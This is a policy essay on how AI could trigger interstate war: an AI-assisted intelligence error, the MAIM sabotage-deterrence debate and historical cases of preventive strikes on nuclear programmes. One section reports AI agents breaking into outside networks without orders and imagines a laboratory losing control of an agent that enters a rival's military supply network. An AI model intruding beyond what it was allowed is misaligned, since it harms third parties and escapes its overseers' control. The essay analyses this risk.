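In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a commentary for The Intercept, Sam Biddle (2026) argues that the incident deserved far more attention than speculation about AI systems with bad intentions. He writes that it could have led to human extinction. Extinction would have required a long series of further decisions by both governments, any of which could have gone the other way. But Biddle is right that the danger came from a person using an ordinary tool for a routine job.

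The second use of AI, to format the report, may have done as much harm as the first. Officers are used to trusting standard intelligence reports, and they had little reason to suspect that a chatbot had supplied this one's main finding. How much this matters depends on the circumstances of the warning. The table shows how likely it is that an attack is really coming after an alarm from a hypothetical system that detects 99 percent of real attacks but also gives some false alarms.

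| Situation | Chance of attack before the alarm | False alarms when no attack is coming | Chance of attack after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| Crisis | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| Crisis, less reliable system | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 50% |

In calm times, even a state that would strike first at a 20 percent chance of being attacked should ignore the alarm, but in a crisis the same alarm would be enough for a state that requires an 80 percent chance. If that state's leaders believe that the system gives one false alarm in a thousand when the true rate is one in a hundred, they will estimate the chance of attack at 91 percent instead of 50 percent, and will strike when, by their own standard, they should wait.

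Such mistakes may become more common as armed forces use AI more widely. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth released a strategy that ordered the Pentagon to make AI available to about three million military and civilian staff at every classification level. Intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and have no common standards for checking the results. AI could also help analysts catch errors, and an officer with a good system might have found the mistake about the ship sooner.

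The error arose in a regional war, not in a direct confrontation between the United States and China. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that research on AI has neglected such wars, which can draw in great powers on opposite sides. They think the United States and the Soviet Union kept their smaller conflicts from escalating partly because the two governments could talk to each other and had hours to decide. Officials had enough time to check the report on the Chinese ship, but might not have enough to check a warning of a cyberattack on their command networks.

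### When an AI agent attacks without orders

An AI agent could also cause a false alarm by breaking into a rival state's networks without being told to. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face this way, and Anthropic has disclosed similar break-ins by its own systems. These incidents involved companies, but a foreign military might mistake such an intrusion into its network for the start of a war.

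In the invented example, State A's laboratory might lose control of an AI agent during a test, and the agent might enter the network that manages State B's military supplies. B's engineers would discover the intrusion and perhaps trace it to computers in A. They would then have to work out whether A's government had ordered an attack, A's spies were collecting information, criminals had taken over the laboratory's computers, or the agent was acting on its own. The intrusion could leave much the same traces in each case. B also could not easily tell what would happen next, because spies and attackers often begin the same way, by getting into a network and staying there.

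A's government would presumably deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty. Blaming a private company might not help. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the Go-playing program made by the company DeepMind. Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If B's leaders think the same way about A's laboratory, they will see little difference between an accident there and an act of the state.

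The risk of war would increase if the agent continued after A's government had promised to stop it. B would see the promise broken within hours and might conclude that A was lying. Suppose B thought there was a 30 percent chance that the intrusion was the start of a disabling attack. It would strike first if its threshold for striking were 20 percent, but not if it were 80 percent. B's threshold is lower when it already fears that a first strike could disarm it, so an uncontrolled agent is most dangerous in that situation.

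B would still have reasons to wait. The intrusion might have done little damage, and a counterattack could start the war that B feared. Shenk and colleagues report a RAND exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which participants playing the US president's senior security advisers found they needed to know who was responsible before they could decide how to respond internationally. Real leaders would probably want the same information, but a proper investigation can take weeks.

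A could make its denial more believable by helping B find and remove the agent. But that might require A to reveal how the agent works and which weaknesses it exploited, which A would be reluctant to do in a race.

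## Deterring a rival's AI programme by threatening sabotage

States could deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

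Critics at several research organisations objected. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in a magazine that Hendrycks edits and his centre funds. Delaney then reviewed the dispute in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) and estimated how likely the main claims were to be true. Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and had been one of the critics.

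### The argument for MAIM

The argument has four premises:

1. A state would see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival.
2. It could detect the bid in time to act.
3. It could sabotage the project at an acceptable cost.
4. The rival would believe the threat.

If all four are true, a state that makes such a bid should expect to lose its project, so it has reason to hold back.

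Hendrycks and Khoja defend the first premise by arguing that a state with superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else. An American promise to use the AI peacefully would not reassure Russia, because of the commitment problem. Even America's allies would have reason to worry, because the AI might escape human control.

They think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Other states could probably interfere with it. Advanced AI development needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

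Delaney lists several possible forms of sabotage: cyberattacks on training runs, covert damage to data centres, assassinations of researchers, conventional missile strikes and, at the extreme, nuclear weapons. He thinks attacks become much less likely as they become more severe.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on the threat of sabotage before the rival has a weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption, though most such sabotage would be preventive, because no attack would be imminent.

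Delaney and his colleague Peter Wildeford had objected that sabotage is less reliable than nuclear retaliation and harder to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because sabotage that ruins a project works no matter who carried it out. However, they also want states to use small acts of sabotage as warnings, and a warning works only if the victim understands it. American engineers who found a corrupted training run might blame a software fault or the wrong country.

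The penalty is also different. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND pointed out that a state loses its programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival destroys it, so the state may decide it has little to lose by continuing. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligence, made a similar objection.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a successful project would be worth G to the state that built it, the attempt costs K, and rivals have a chance q of stopping it. If they stop it, they also inflict further damage D. The state expects to gain (1 − q)G − qD − K from trying, so the threat deters it only if

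q > (G − K) / (G + D).

The values below are invented.

| Value of success, G | Cost of trying, K | Further damage, D | Chance of being stopped needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 94% |

In the first row, the state loses only its investment if rivals stop it, so the rivals need a 90 percent chance of success to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state expecting sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. That raises K, as in the second row, but good protection would also make sabotage less likely to work. Rivals could instead inflict more damage, at a greater risk of war. As the last row shows, the leader is harder to deter when superintelligence appears more valuable, although a laggard then also has more reason to sabotage the project.

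Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. Sabotage that gradually increased could slow the project and steer it away from the riskiest methods. A government that ignored every warning and request for talks would also reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then consider "sober next steps". They do not say what these steps would be, but they could presumably include war.

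### Whether the rival would feel threatened enough

Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the state threatening sabotage, although the roles could be reversed and Russia could take China's place. He estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. He defines near-total disempowerment as the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power.

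Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether either country could get that far ahead, since the two were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. But Chinese leaders may not expect this. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Spies could tell Beijing what an American laboratory had built, but predicting its effect on the balance of power would be much harder. China might also expect to catch up by stealing the model, although a shortage of chips could limit its use of the copy.

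Some critics, including Abecassis, doubt that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and military hackers already have the job of spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their computers. Leaders would therefore probably have the means of sabotage, but to use them they would also have to believe that the danger justified a confrontation.

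### Detection and red lines

A red line is a threshold that would provoke a response if crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing one at intelligence recursion. Abecassis objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years.

Delaney explains that MAIM faces a problem if AI progress is very fast, because China could be taken by surprise, or if it is slow, because the United States might never gain a decisive lead. Suppose China needed two months to detect a recursion and three more to prepare and authorise sabotage. A recursion that took three months would finish before China could act. If it took ten years, China would have plenty of time to act but might be able to keep up without attacking. Delaney considers a period between these extremes likely, which favours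 MAIM, but nobody has observed a full recursion.

It may also be unclear when a recursion begins. A company might give AI systems 30 percent of its research one year and 60 percent the next, while people still chose the projects. Delaney warns that a government could exploit this through "salami-slicing", expanding its programme so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft entering NATO airspace. It is unclear exactly what would make a NATO country shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would.

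Everyone would notice a national blackout, and radar can track an aircraft, but much AI research happens out of sight. Rivals may also have left the American grid alone because they saw little to gain from attacking it in peacetime. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a red line as vague as "AGI" would not work. They hope governments can clarify their limits through continuing talks and, if those fail, through early acts of sabotage.

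Poor information could also lead a state to attack a project that posed no immediate danger. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise this concern, and another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, adds that sudden advances could catch governments off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence brings these risks, with or without MAIM. But if governments came to see sabotage as normal, they might attempt it on weaker evidence. MAIM would make the race safer only if its talks and inspections prevented more attacks than its threats encouraged.

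### Sabotage without a wider war

Delaney estimates that if China expected to be disempowered, there is about a 60 percent chance it would delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage. The concentration of computing power in large data centres would help China. The United States could move its work underground or spread training across many sites, but this would take time and money. China might also claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model. Even if the claim were false, the US military might hesitate to trust the model with important tasks.

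The main reason to doubt this strategy is the risk of escalation. AI data centres support the wider economy and the armed forces, so the United States might see an attack on one as more hostile than China intended. States already carry out cyberattacks on each other, but a missile strike on a nuclear power's territory would go far beyond current practice.

Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think those words better describe an attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence, which they think other states could treat as an act of war. They expect international norms to change as governments understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But the first state to bomb a data centre to stop such an attempt might do so before the norms had changed.

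Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is weak because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while MAIM would have to work between the United States and China, which both have them.

### The Iranian strikes on data centres

Iran has already attacked commercial data centres. On 1 March 2026, its drones damaged three in the Middle East belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, the attack was a response to Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. AWS confirmed structural damage, power interruptions and water damage from fire suppression systems. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported American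 military and intelligence operations.

The strikes show that a state may treat a private company's data centre as a military target, and that drones can do serious damage to one. They are weaker evidence that MAIM would work. Iran was already at war, so it did not have to decide whether to start one, and the facilities were not on American soil. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* points out that most American and Chinese data centres will be inside their own countries, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

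It is also unclear how much such strikes would delay an AI project. The damage AWS confirmed does not show whether any AI training stopped. A company with spare capacity elsewhere might recover quickly, but replacing a very large training site would be harder. A single training run could soon need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city, according to *Data Center Warfare*.

An attacker would also have to consider how the victim might respond. In *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, an article for CSIS, Harding proposes that the United States do more to protect technology companies, share more intelligence with them and consider insuring them against acts of war. She also wants it to meet the first challenge to this policy with decisive force. If Washington adopted the policy, Chinese leaders would have to expect a severe response to an attack on a US data centre.

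### The options in the CNAS study

In an August 2026 study for CNAS, Jacob Stokes, a former national security adviser to Joe Biden, considers American attacks on Chinese AI infrastructure. He describes several ways a trailing state might try to stop the leading one.

The first option is sabotage, by physically infiltrating the rival's facilities or by cyberattack. Stokes, quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, writes that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". His reason, reported in *Съветник на Обама* on the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, is that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal behaviour short of war. He describes the last option, attacking with missiles and bombs, as the most dangerous and the most likely to cause escalation. He notes that conventional weapons could destroy data centres, but that bombing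 would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed in their relations.

Stokes wants policymakers to think through such scenarios in advance, as their predecessors did with nuclear weapons. TechRadar's headline turned this into a call to bomb Chinese data centres. Its article also claims that he treats AGI as inevitable, but CNAS explicitly declines to judge whether or when it will emerge. Of the study's main recommendations, the closest to the headline is a scenario exercise to rehearse in what circumstances, and how, Washington might act to prevent a Chinese AGI. Stokes also recommends diplomatic talks with China and better tracking of leading models' performance and of the computing power and other inputs that AGI would require. Better tracking could make a mistaken attack less likely.

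The Chinese response shows how other governments might interpret such a threat. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the state-run Global Times, compares talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It also raises the concern that the idea could become official policy, since people move between CNAS and the government. The editorial is not a statement of Chinese policy, but its tone is defiant, and it gives no sign that China would slow its AI work if threatened.

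MAIM would also give China the same right to threaten American data centres. TechRadar makes this point by asking whether China would be justified in bombing them to protect itself. Americans who support MAIM have to accept that possibility, and US voters would probably react to a Chinese threat much as *Global Times* reacted to Stokes.

### Whether the leader would back down

Delaney estimates a chance of about 60 percent that the United States would give way if China carried out serious sabotage. He argues that American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that the United States could achieve most of its aims alongside a powerful China. China might also agree to limit its own AI work in return. If China attacked American projects while continuing to race, the United States would be much more likely to escalate.

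American leaders might still ignore a Chinese threat of sabotage, either to avoid looking weak or because they assumed China was bluffing. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. Starting with minor sabotage could make China's threats more believable, but each attack would give the United States another reason to retaliate.

Multiplying Delaney's three estimates (70, 60 and 60 percent) gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months. These are one analyst's judgements, and the last two, that China would attack and that the United States would back down, depend on each other. If Washington publicly promised severe retaliation, both would be less likely. Reducing each estimate to 40 percent would lower the overall chance to about 11 percent.

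### Whether the balance could last

Even if the United States backed down, either country could later try to build superintelligence in secret. Delaney therefore thinks lasting restraint would depend on verification, because each side would otherwise be tempted to break the agreement before the other did.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would lead to agreements on inspection. They mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and methods for checking where AI chips are. In the meantime, they want governments to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. The revised RAND paper on preventive attack recommends dispersed, well-protected data centres, which is nearly the opposite.

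Delaney says that people who favour MAIM could support building data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and oppose the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could see what was happening inside. But a laboratory that a rival can watch and disrupt is also easier to steal from, and the thief may not be a state that wants to slow the race. Stronger security could prevent theft but make war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its models.

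### Description, prediction or policy

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claimed both that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers and that governments should make it more stable. Delaney separates these claims because some responses to their paper had confused them. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the paper, adds to the confusion by stating that states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects, because a threat of sabotage has failed to deter if the state has to carry it out.

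MAIM is unconvincing as a description of the present. Governments can spy on AI companies and attack their networks, but deterrence also requires a rival to hold back because it fears such an attack. There is no public evidence that the United States or China has slowed an AI project for this reason. Secret threats are possible, but a threat that almost nobody in the rival government knows about would have little effect.

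MAIM could come about, but it depends on several uncertain judgements by both governments. Cyberattacks on AI projects are much easier to imagine than a stable arrangement in which fear of attack keeps both countries from racing.

MAIM makes most sense as a policy proposal, but whether it is a good one depends on the alternative. Delaney compares a nuclear war caused by sabotage, a negotiated slowdown and an American race to superintelligence that China does not try to stop. Someone who thinks superintelligence will almost certainly escape control without a long pause may accept a risk of military strikes to secure that pause. Someone who thinks the safety problems are easier to solve, or that nuclear war would be worse, has less reason to accept that risk. People also disagree about how bad it would be for either country to dominate the future.

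Some alternatives do not depend on threats of attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr calls MAIM compelling but wants another way to control AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose preparing to ride out the transition to AGI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to such proposals in general that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. That is a good argument for inspections, but threats of sabotage could make inspections harder to negotiate, because a government that let inspectors into its data centres would be showing its rival what to attack.

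## When leaders held back and when they did not: the historical record

Nobody knows whether American leaders would exploit a short lead in AI, or whether Chinese leaders would sabotage a laboratory to end that lead. But earlier governments have faced similar choices, mostly over nuclear weapons. Some had a weapon their enemies lacked, while others watched a rival build one and had to decide whether to attack before it was ready.

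### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Within weeks of getting the bomb, it used two against Japan. The United States and Japan had been at war for more than three years, Japan could not retaliate with atomic bombs, and American planners expected many of their soldiers to die in an invasion. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017), 85 percent of Americans approved of the bombings at the time.

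The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his permission. His commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible.

Some prominent people thought the United States should use its nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union, or at least threaten to. Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* examines their case for fighting a war with a few primitive atomic bombs to avoid a later one in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. Blackwell's review of the book, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, lists the advocates Quester discusses, including Winston Churchill, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Leo Szilard, and Leslie Groves, the general who had run the project to build the bomb.

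Russell was an unlikely member of this group, since he was on the political left and later campaigned against nuclear weapons. He wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb, and would have carried out the threat if necessary. As Blackwell explains, Russell's main aim was to prevent a general nuclear war, which he thought would be much worse than a one-sided war. He hoped the result would be a world government.

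Quester found few people who advocated preventive war in public, but more may have favoured it in private. Gentile, a historian of American air power, writes that the idea became widespread after 1945. Leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans liked to think their country never struck first. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF review of his work, the historian Marc Trachtenberg also believes the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars have thought.

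Truman's government rejected preventive war. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned his speech. A few days later Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, not of free democracies.

There were practical reasons for restraint too. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. The Strategic Air Command, which would have delivered them, was new and struggled to work out how to use so few. Officials also thought they had more time than they did, which may have made it easier to put off a decision to use their advantage. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, but it tested one the following month.

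Quester thought the United States did not start a preventive war against the Soviet Union in the late 1940s mainly because a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. He also doubted that such a war would have solved the problem of nuclear weapons for good. The moral explanation is hard to separate from the practical one in those years, because the American bombs might not have been enough to win. Separating them is slightly easier in the early 1950s, since by 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had far fewer. President Eisenhower wondered in a private memorandum that year whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, but he never started one, and in 1954 his administration formally ruled out preventive war.

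### The reasons given in NSC 68

*NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy paper of April 1950, contains the fullest official argument against attacking. It compares four courses: continuing existing policies, withdrawing into isolation, going to war, and rapidly building up the strength of the United States and its allies. The American monopoly had already ended, so the paper is better evidence of how officials thought about a shrinking advantage than of why they had not attacked earlier.

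The drafters took the case for war seriously and called one of its arguments powerful "in the light of history". They rejected it for several reasons:

- Atomic attacks alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender.
- Soviet forces could still take over most or all of Europe and Asia, and a long war would devastate Western Europe.
- Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, even if most rallied behind the war effort.
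- Foreigners, especially Western Europeans, would be even more likely to think the war unjust, which would make it hard to build a stable order afterwards.

The reasons were connected. The Soviet army could punish an American attack by invading Western Europe, which in effect made America's allies hostages. So the Soviet Union could deter the United States to some extent even before it had an atomic bomb.

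NSC 68 warned that without a change of policy the United States could face a disastrous situation by 1954, once Soviet nuclear forces had grown. This resembles the two-period model of preventive war, in which a declining state compares fighting now with giving in later. But that model leaves out the option NSC 68 recommended, which was to slow or reverse the decline by building up American and allied forces. A state that is losing its lead in AI has the same option, and it might prefer to spend more on computing power or network defence than to attack.

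NSC-68 ruled out an attack unless it was a response to a blow that was "on its way or about to be delivered", but it wanted American forces to be ready to strike before such a blow landed. It therefore rejected preventive war but accepted pre-emption. NSC-68 also argued for a large increase in military spending, which was a reason to make the alternatives look bad, so it may overstate how much moral objections had influenced anyone.

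### Gas in the Second World War

Both sides in Europe had large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War, but neither used it in the main battles. The Geneva Protocol had banned its use, and many leaders remembered the gas attacks of the First World War with disgust. Germany had developed a much deadlier gas that the Allies did not have. Its experts told Hitler that the Allies probably had it too, and this mistaken belief may have helped to deter him.

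Disgust cannot be the whole explanation. Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its death camps. Italy used gas against Ethiopian troops in the 1930s, and Japan used it against Chinese troops. Neither Ethiopia nor China could respond with gas of its own. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study using gas against Germany. They advised against it, largely because they thought that it would not be decisive and that Germany would retaliate.

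Restraint could also have failed by accident. In December 1943, German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was secretly carrying gas bombs, intended for retaliation if Germany used gas first. The gas killed Allied servicemen and Italian civilians. If the Allies had mistaken this for a German gas attack, they might have retaliated with gas.

### Two plans to attack China's nuclear programme

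President Kennedy seriously considered using force to stop China from building a bomb. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, his options included attacking Chinese facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. His envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1963 but got no encouragement. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided to accept a Chinese test rather than attack without provocation. China tested its first bomb the next month.

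Fuhrmann thinks American officials held back partly because they considered the military costs too high. A State Department study also gave them reason to expect that a small Chinese arsenal would have little effect on the balance of power, since the United States would remain so much stronger. AI differs greatly in this respect, because some people expect the first state that succeeds to dominate the rest.

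Five years later the Soviet Union considered a similar attack. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and that August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. China had a small number of nuclear weapons by then. The Soviet Union did not attack, and China agreed to border talks that autumn.

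The question in Washington might have been sincere or meant to frighten Beijing. If it was a bluff, it may have worked, which would make the case an example of successful coercion rather than restraint. Either way, Soviet leaders had good reasons not to attack. They could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, and they might have faced a long war with a country of about 800 million people.

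### Leaders who attacked

Most of these restraints were missing when Japan attacked China with biological weapons in the 1930s and 1940s. China could not respond in kind, and Japan had signed the Geneva Protocol but not ratified it. Secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to establish what had happened. The weapons were unreliable, and many Japanese soldiers fell ill during a campaign in 1942, but this did not stop the army from using them. Doubt about whether a weapon will work is therefore a weak restraint when leaders think failure will do them little harm.

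Israel has twice bombed a reactor in a surprise attack. In June 1981 it destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Iranian aircraft had slightly damaged the year before. Fuhrmann reports that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq would otherwise have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. International inspectors were monitoring the reactor, which France had supplied for peaceful purposes, so many governments condemned the attack.

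Whether the raid worked is still disputed. It destroyed the reactor, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that it led Iraq to start a larger and more secret weapons programme. Destroying an AI laboratory could have a similar effect if the victim rebuilt it in secret.

In 2007 Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Bush thought the attack would be militarily easy, but he refused because bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel then carried out the attack itself and said nothing officially about its role for more than ten years. Few leaders criticised the attack. Syria bulldozed the site and did not retaliate. Israel's silence may have helped by making it easier for the Syrian government to avoid a public humiliation that demanded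 a response.

Stuxnet caused even less of a crisis. The computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Neither government has officially admitted responsibility. Iran soon replaced the machines and later attacked Saudi Aramco's computers, perhaps partly in response. The operation delayed Iran's nuclear programme somewhat without causing a war, which makes it the best precedent for limited sabotage of an AI programme, though such sabotage may have to be repeated.

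The strikes on Iran in June 2025 were much larger. Israel began bombing nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists on 13 June, two days before American and Iranian officials were due to hold talks. On 22 June American bombers hit three nuclear sites, including one deep inside a mountain. US intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, although it had enriched uranium close to weapons grade.

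Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. It then attacked an American base in Qatar, but it gave warning first and nobody died there. A ceasefire followed on 24 June. In an early assessment that reached the press, American intelligence analysts estimated that Iran's nuclear programme had been delayed by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

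Within nine months of the strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, the United States was fighting Iran again, and Iranian drones were hitting commercial data centres. The strikes had at first looked like evidence that a state could attack a major nuclear programme and keep the war short, but they left both sides with an unresolved dispute and less information about what remained of the programme.

### When states attack nuclear programmes

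Leaders have considered many more attacks on nuclear facilities than they have carried out. Fuhrmann's list includes an Egyptian plan to hit Israel's main nuclear facility in 1967, a Soviet request for American help in attacking a South African plant in the 1970s, and American plans to strike North Korea in 1994. Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s and then called it off at the last minute.

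In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) assembled data on every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that a country was more likely to do either when it had a history of violent conflict with the target state, when the target's government was highly autocratic, and when the two states had conflicting foreign policy interests. Other researchers later reproduced the result for violent conflict from the original data, but did not test whether it would hold under different assumptions.

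Fear of retaliation and international condemnation had much less effect than earlier scholars thought. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept significant consequences if they think a rival's bomb would seriously threaten them.

This seems to conflict with individual cases. American officials worried about the military costs of attacking China, Bush worried about blowback, and Indian officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". The difference may arise partly because the data set counts governments that considered an attack, including those that drew up a plan, looked at the costs and abandoned it. It is therefore good evidence of why leaders consider attacking, but weaker evidence of why they decide against it.

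These findings give mixed grounds for concern when applied to AI. The United States and China fought each other in Korea in the 1950s and have conflicting interests over Taiwan. American officials also regard China's government as autocratic. But China has nuclear weapons, and nearly every attack in the historical record was on a country without them. One exception was in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's main nuclear facility during a war and missed.

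The target's layout also matters. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility that Israel could destroy in a single raid, whereas Iran had several. An AI programme that depends on one enormous data centre looks more like the Iraqi and Syrian programmes, at least until its owners copy the model elsewhere.

### Comparing the explanations

Three explanations for restraint recur in these cases: fear of retaliation, doubt that an attack would work, and moral or legal norms. The table compares the first two, which are easier to observe.

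| Case | What happened | Could the target hit back? | Prospects of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | No attack | Yes, by invading Western Europe | Poor, with few bombs |
| Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | No use in the main battles | Yes, in kind | Unlikely to be decisive |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | No attack | Yes, with conventional forces in Asia | Probably a delay |
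| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | No attack | Yes, with a large army and a few nuclear weapons | Uncertain |
| Japan's biological attacks in China | Repeated use | Not in kind | Unreliable |
| Osirak, 1981 | Attack | Weakly, since Iraq was at war with Iran | Good, with one main target |
| Syria, 2007 | Attack | Weakly | Good, with one main target |
| Stuxnet | Cyberattack | Yes, but not at once | Good, but temporary |
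| Iran, June 2025 | Attack | Yes, with missiles | Uncertain, with several targets |

Fear of retaliation is consistent with most of the cases. Leaders usually attacked targets that could do little to retaliate and left stronger ones alone. The 2025 attack on Iran fits less well because Iran had many missiles, although Israel had damaged its air defences and badly weakened its ally Hezbollah the year before. A strong state is both harder to disarm and better able to retaliate, so doubt about success and fear of retaliation often discourage the same attacks, and the cases cannot show which mattered more.

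Norms are more useful for explaining cases where a state had little to fear. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against enemies that had none. She compared the bombing of Japan with the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the 1991 Gulf War. She argued that American leaders gradually came to see nuclear weapons as unlike other weapons, and their use as something a civilised country does not do. A similar change may have contributed to Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, though the United States hardly needed them.

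The main rival view is that leaders refrained out of self-interest. The Soviet Union and China supported North Vietnam and might have responded to a nuclear attack on it. Scientists who studied tactical nuclear weapons for the Pentagon during the war also concluded that using them in Vietnam would do little good, and that the other side could gain more from using them in return. But the two explanations can reinforce each other, because soldiers have less reason to plan for a weapon that political leaders will almost certainly refuse to use.

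A norm can also restrain leaders who don't share it, if they expect others to punish them for breaking it. Bush's worry about blowback over Syria is an example. When leaders hold back for this reason, secrecy removes much of the restraint, because others can't punish a government for an attack they don't know it carried out.

### What the public would accept

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested for a taboo against using nuclear weapons by asking Americans to respond to a fictional news story. In the story, the United States could use conventional or nuclear missiles to destroy an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was working on a nuclear bomb. When both had a 90 percent chance of success, only about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear option. When the conventional missiles had a 45 percent chance, about half did.

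Opposition to using nuclear weapons gives way to a military advantage more easily than a strict taboo would. Press and colleagues found that people who opposed using nuclear weapons did so mainly because it might set a precedent and lead other states to use them against the United States or its allies. That concern is prudent, but it is a calculation about consequences.

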